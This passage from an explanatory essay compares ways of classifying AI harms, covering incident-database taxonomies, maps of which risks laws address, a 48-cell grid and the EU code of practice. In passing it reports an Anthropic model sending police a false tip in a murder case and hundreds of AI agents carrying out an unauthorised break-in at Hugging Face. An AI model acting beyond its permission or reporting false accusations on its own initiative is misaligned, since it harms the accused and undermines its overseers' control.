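In the Dutch affair, an investigator who settled on "biased model" as the cause would overlook the officials who presumed guilt and the court that upheld the repayments. An investigator who began with the victims would find the officials and the court sooner, because the parents complained about letters, debts and rejected appeals, not software. The severity of the harm explains why the government resigned, but the severity label would have been the same if the model had ignored nationality.

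The severity scale hardly applies to the last two cases, because neither is an event that an official could grade. The victim label works better for them because it at least identifies an interest that somebody could protect, such as variety in research. It works less well for people who live beside a gas turbine, because the word "ecosystem" leaves out individuals.

One remedy, notifying the victims, requires knowing who they are. After the false tip became public, the Trump administration required AI companies to notify the people and organizations affected by such incidents, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic could notify a police department, but nobody could notify the patients who might have benefited from research that didn't happen.

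### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database applies several taxonomies to the same records. Its *List of taxonomies* includes one for harms, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and one for technical causes, called Goals, Methods, and Failures. It also includes the MIT AI Risk Repository's taxonomies of causes and domains.

CSET's coders use a field called "Harm Distribution Basis" to record whether harm fell unequally on people because of a trait such as race, sex, age or disability, rather than treating a group as a separate kind of victim. A biased hiring tool can therefore be recorded both as harm to particular applicants and as unequal harm based on a trait such as sex. This fits the view that group harm is the sum of harms to members, but it also preserves information about how the harm was distributed, which the sum alone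 would lose.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the framework behind the CSET scheme. An AI harm requires an entity that suffers it, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The coders label near misses separately. The Dutch affair and the break-in easily meet these conditions. The false tip is at most a near miss. The narrowing of research has no particular victim, and a data centre's electricity use isn't a consequence of how an AI system behaves, so both would probably not count as AI harms.

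The MIT labels show that incident records contain far more of some kinds of harm than others. The AI Incident Database's page on these labels covers 988 incidents and gives counts for the five largest domains, leaving about 40 incidents for the other two. The table compares these counts with the catalogue of risks that people have written about.

| Domain | Share of catalogued risks | Share of 988 incidents |
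|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 29% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 4% | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harms | 26% | 4% |

The last row contains most of the slow and widely shared harms, including inequality, concentrated power, overreliance and pollution. They make up about a quarter of the risks that experts list but only one in 25 of the recorded incidents.

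The largest subdomains give a rough idea of which levels dominate, though the domains themselves aren't levels. Systems that lack capability or robustness account for 253 incidents, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation for 193. Together they make up 45% of the total, and most of these cases hurt particular people. Unfair discrimination, which often harms a group, accounts for 115. Among the five largest subdomains, the one that most clearly concerns society is disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, with 84 incidents.

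Diffuse harms are rarely recorded as incidents because an entry needs an event that somebody noticed. The turbines beside the data centre in Memphis could qualify because they are in a specific place and neighbours complained about them, but the electricity used by the world's other data centres, taken as a whole, has no single location or group of complainants.

Counting incidents also hides how many victims each one had. The database counts the Dutch affair, which had tens of thousands of victims, as one incident, the same as the case of the student handcuffed over a bag of chips.

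Software produced the MIT labels automatically, and the database describes its account of the taxonomy as provisional. The totals show why readers need the definitions. Of the 988 incidents, 416 have the label "intentional", but only 281 name a human as the main cause and another eight name neither a human nor an AI system. So at least

416 − 281 − 8 = 127

incidents must combine "intentional" with "AI". Anyone who forgot how broadly the Repository defines intent would conclude that AI systems had acted with malice at least 127 times.

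Allmendinger and colleagues' two language models agreed well enough on victims and on causes to support comparisons between large categories. Their agreement is a weak basis for claims about a category of a dozen incidents, where a few disagreements could change the total by a third.

### Which risks the law covers

Researchers at MIT and CSET have also applied the Repository's categories to laws and other official documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* covers more than 1,000 of these documents, mostly from the United States, using a snapshot of a collection taken on 23 March 2026. A language model classified the documents, and the researchers are still validating the classifications.

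In an earlier round with about 950 documents, the best-covered risks were governance failures, security weaknesses in AI systems, and a lack of transparency. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* lists the least covered as AI welfare, multi-agent risks (from many AI systems interacting), and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. Governance failure may rank first partly by mistake, because a Substack summary of the report says the model is too quick to apply that label when a document uses broad terms such as "risk management". The summary also says the team replaced a five-point scale of coverage with a more reliable three-point one.

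In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 U.S. federal documents, some enacted and some only proposed. They measured breadth, the share of documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those that describe clear measures against it. The documents mentioned security, robustness and governance far more often than environmental harm, multi-agent risks and most socioeconomic risks. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it covered it well, which usually meant including at least a paragraph of specific measures.

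They also compared the documents with the Delphi panel's ratings of how vulnerable each economic sector is. For each risk, they put the rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents about that risk that mention the sector:

divergence = (vulnerability rating − 1) / 4 − share of documents

If experts rate banks' vulnerability to some risk at 4 out of 5, rescaled to 0.75, and 20% of the documents about that risk mention finance, the divergence is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. A positive score doesn't prove that regulation is inadequate, because hardly any sector could appear in 75% of documents. The scores are useful only for comparing sectors. Finance and healthcare received less attention than their vulnerability would suggest, while public administration and national security received a lot.

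Three of the six cases involve risks near the bottom of these maps. The electricity use falls under environmental harm. The narrowing of research is closest to the devaluation of human effort, a category that includes cultural experiences becoming more alike. In the break-in, hundreds of agents worked together without permission, which is a multi-agent risk. The federal documents concentrate on malfunction and security, which a developer can test for, and cover much less of what happens when millions of people use a working product.

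The map can show a gap where a law does apply, because the collection typically leaves out general laws that also cover AI. California's nuisance claim, the families' product liability suits and Florida's complaint against OpenAI all rest on such laws. Florida's complaint uses a statute on unfair trade practices, which the state's Attorney General enforces in the public interest. American cases about chatbots and agents have so far relied heavily on old laws. These laws are less useful against narrower research, where no one has deceived or injured anybody.

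A smaller comparison, done by hand, reached a similar result. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and company policies on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for enforceable measures. The 609 scores averaged 0.64, and only 2% of them were 3. Anthropic's safety policy averaged 2.3 on keeping AI systems under control, higher than the EU AI Act's 1.3, but it averaged only 0.3 on economic and systemic risks. The scores are one person's judgements, and a policy about catastrophic risk has little reason to discuss unemployment. Still, Franklin is probably right that companies won't write binding rules about their own market power.

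*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* also describes autonomous agents as a risk that fits none of its 29 categories. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which maps a taxonomy for AI audits onto other frameworks, found strong coverage of agents only in frameworks written specifically about agents. A company could therefore pass every item on a general checklist and still have no plan for agents that communicate with each other.

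### A grid of 48 cells

If each of the three approaches misses something, the obvious solution is to use all of them at once. Cross-classification means giving every case one label from each scheme and treating each combination as a cell. With four levels, three pathways and four grades of severity, there are

4 × 3 × 4 = 48 cells

The next table leaves out severity and shows where the six cases would go.

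| Level | Misuse | Malfunction | Combined effect of ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | – | Chatbot-related deaths | – |
| Group | – | Dutch benefits affair | – |
| Society | – | – | Narrowing research topics |
| Ecosystem | – | – | Data-centre electricity |

The break-in and the false tip are missing from the table because their direct victims were organisations, which have no level of their own. Adding a level for organisations, as NIST does, would bring the table to 60 cells. Chatbot deaths in which the user planned to kill someone else belong partly under misuse. The Dutch affair also belongs in the row for individuals.

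A grid is useful mainly because it prompts people to consider combinations they might otherwise overlook. Someone who finds the cell for misuse and groups empty might think of fake sexual images, which mostly target women. For malfunction and society, they might think of a popular chatbot that gives millions of voters the wrong polling date. A government could also add its laws to the grid and look for cells with many harms but no law. MIT has started on something like this with its AI Risk Navigator, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes as a prototype that links risks, incidents, governance documents and possible remedies.

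A grid also helps with choosing a remedy. "Serious harm to individuals" covers a teenager's death after months of conversations with a chatbot, a death in a driverless car, and a killing in which somebody used AI as a weapon. The first two may both be malfunctions, and adding the pathway separates them from the third. A regulator would look at product design in the first two cases, while the police would look for a culprit in the third.

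Sorting the 988 incidents into 48 cells would give an average of about 21 per cell, but they wouldn't spread evenly. Half of the cells are for society and ecosystems. If all of the roughly 40 incidents in the two smallest domains belonged there, along with the 84 for disinformation, surveillance and influence, those cells would average about five each, too few to tell a trend from chance variation in reporting. The two diffuse cases can't go in any cell until someone defines a severity grade for harms that aren't events.

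Agreement also falls with every label. Suppose two coders agree on the level for 90% of cases, on the severity for 85% and on the pathway for 80%. If their disagreements are independent, they agree on all three for only

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 61%

of cases, so they would put nearly four in ten incidents in different cells. In practice, a confusing case tends to be confusing in every respect, which would make the overlap somewhat better than this.

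It therefore makes sense to record the three labels separately and combine them only when a question requires it. MIT's incident tracker nearly does this, since a researcher can combine any two of its labels and ignore the others. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI can analyse policy, similarly treats the type of harm as independent of how governance failed, for instance because officials saw a problem but had no authority to act. In the case of the false tip, the police had the authority they needed and lacked only the information.

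Among official frameworks, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to combining the three approaches. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

Under the code, a company considers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These categories mostly describe what could be harmed. The company then examines where each risk could come from, including what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and what tools and users it has access to. Finally, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with limits it set in advance. A company that did all of this properly would know the target, pathway and severity of each risk.

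But the code doesn't require anyone to fill in every combination. The four risks that companies must always examine, such as loss of control and cyberattacks, are all causes of harm, and each company decides which other risks deserve a full analysis. The code has no separate heading for groups, although it covers discrimination under fundamental rights. It lists pollution and concentrated power among the examples to consider, but a company can conclude that its own model adds too little to either to need further work. That conclusion may be true of each company separately even if the combined use of their models causes serious harm.

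The code's rules on reporting incidents also start from events and set much the same deadlines as the AI Act, plus a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could fall under the five-day rule, though it is less clear how the rule applies to a model still being tested. The false tip would probably not be serious enough to report. Deaths linked to chatbots would be reportable if the company accepted that its model had contributed, which OpenAI disputes in court.
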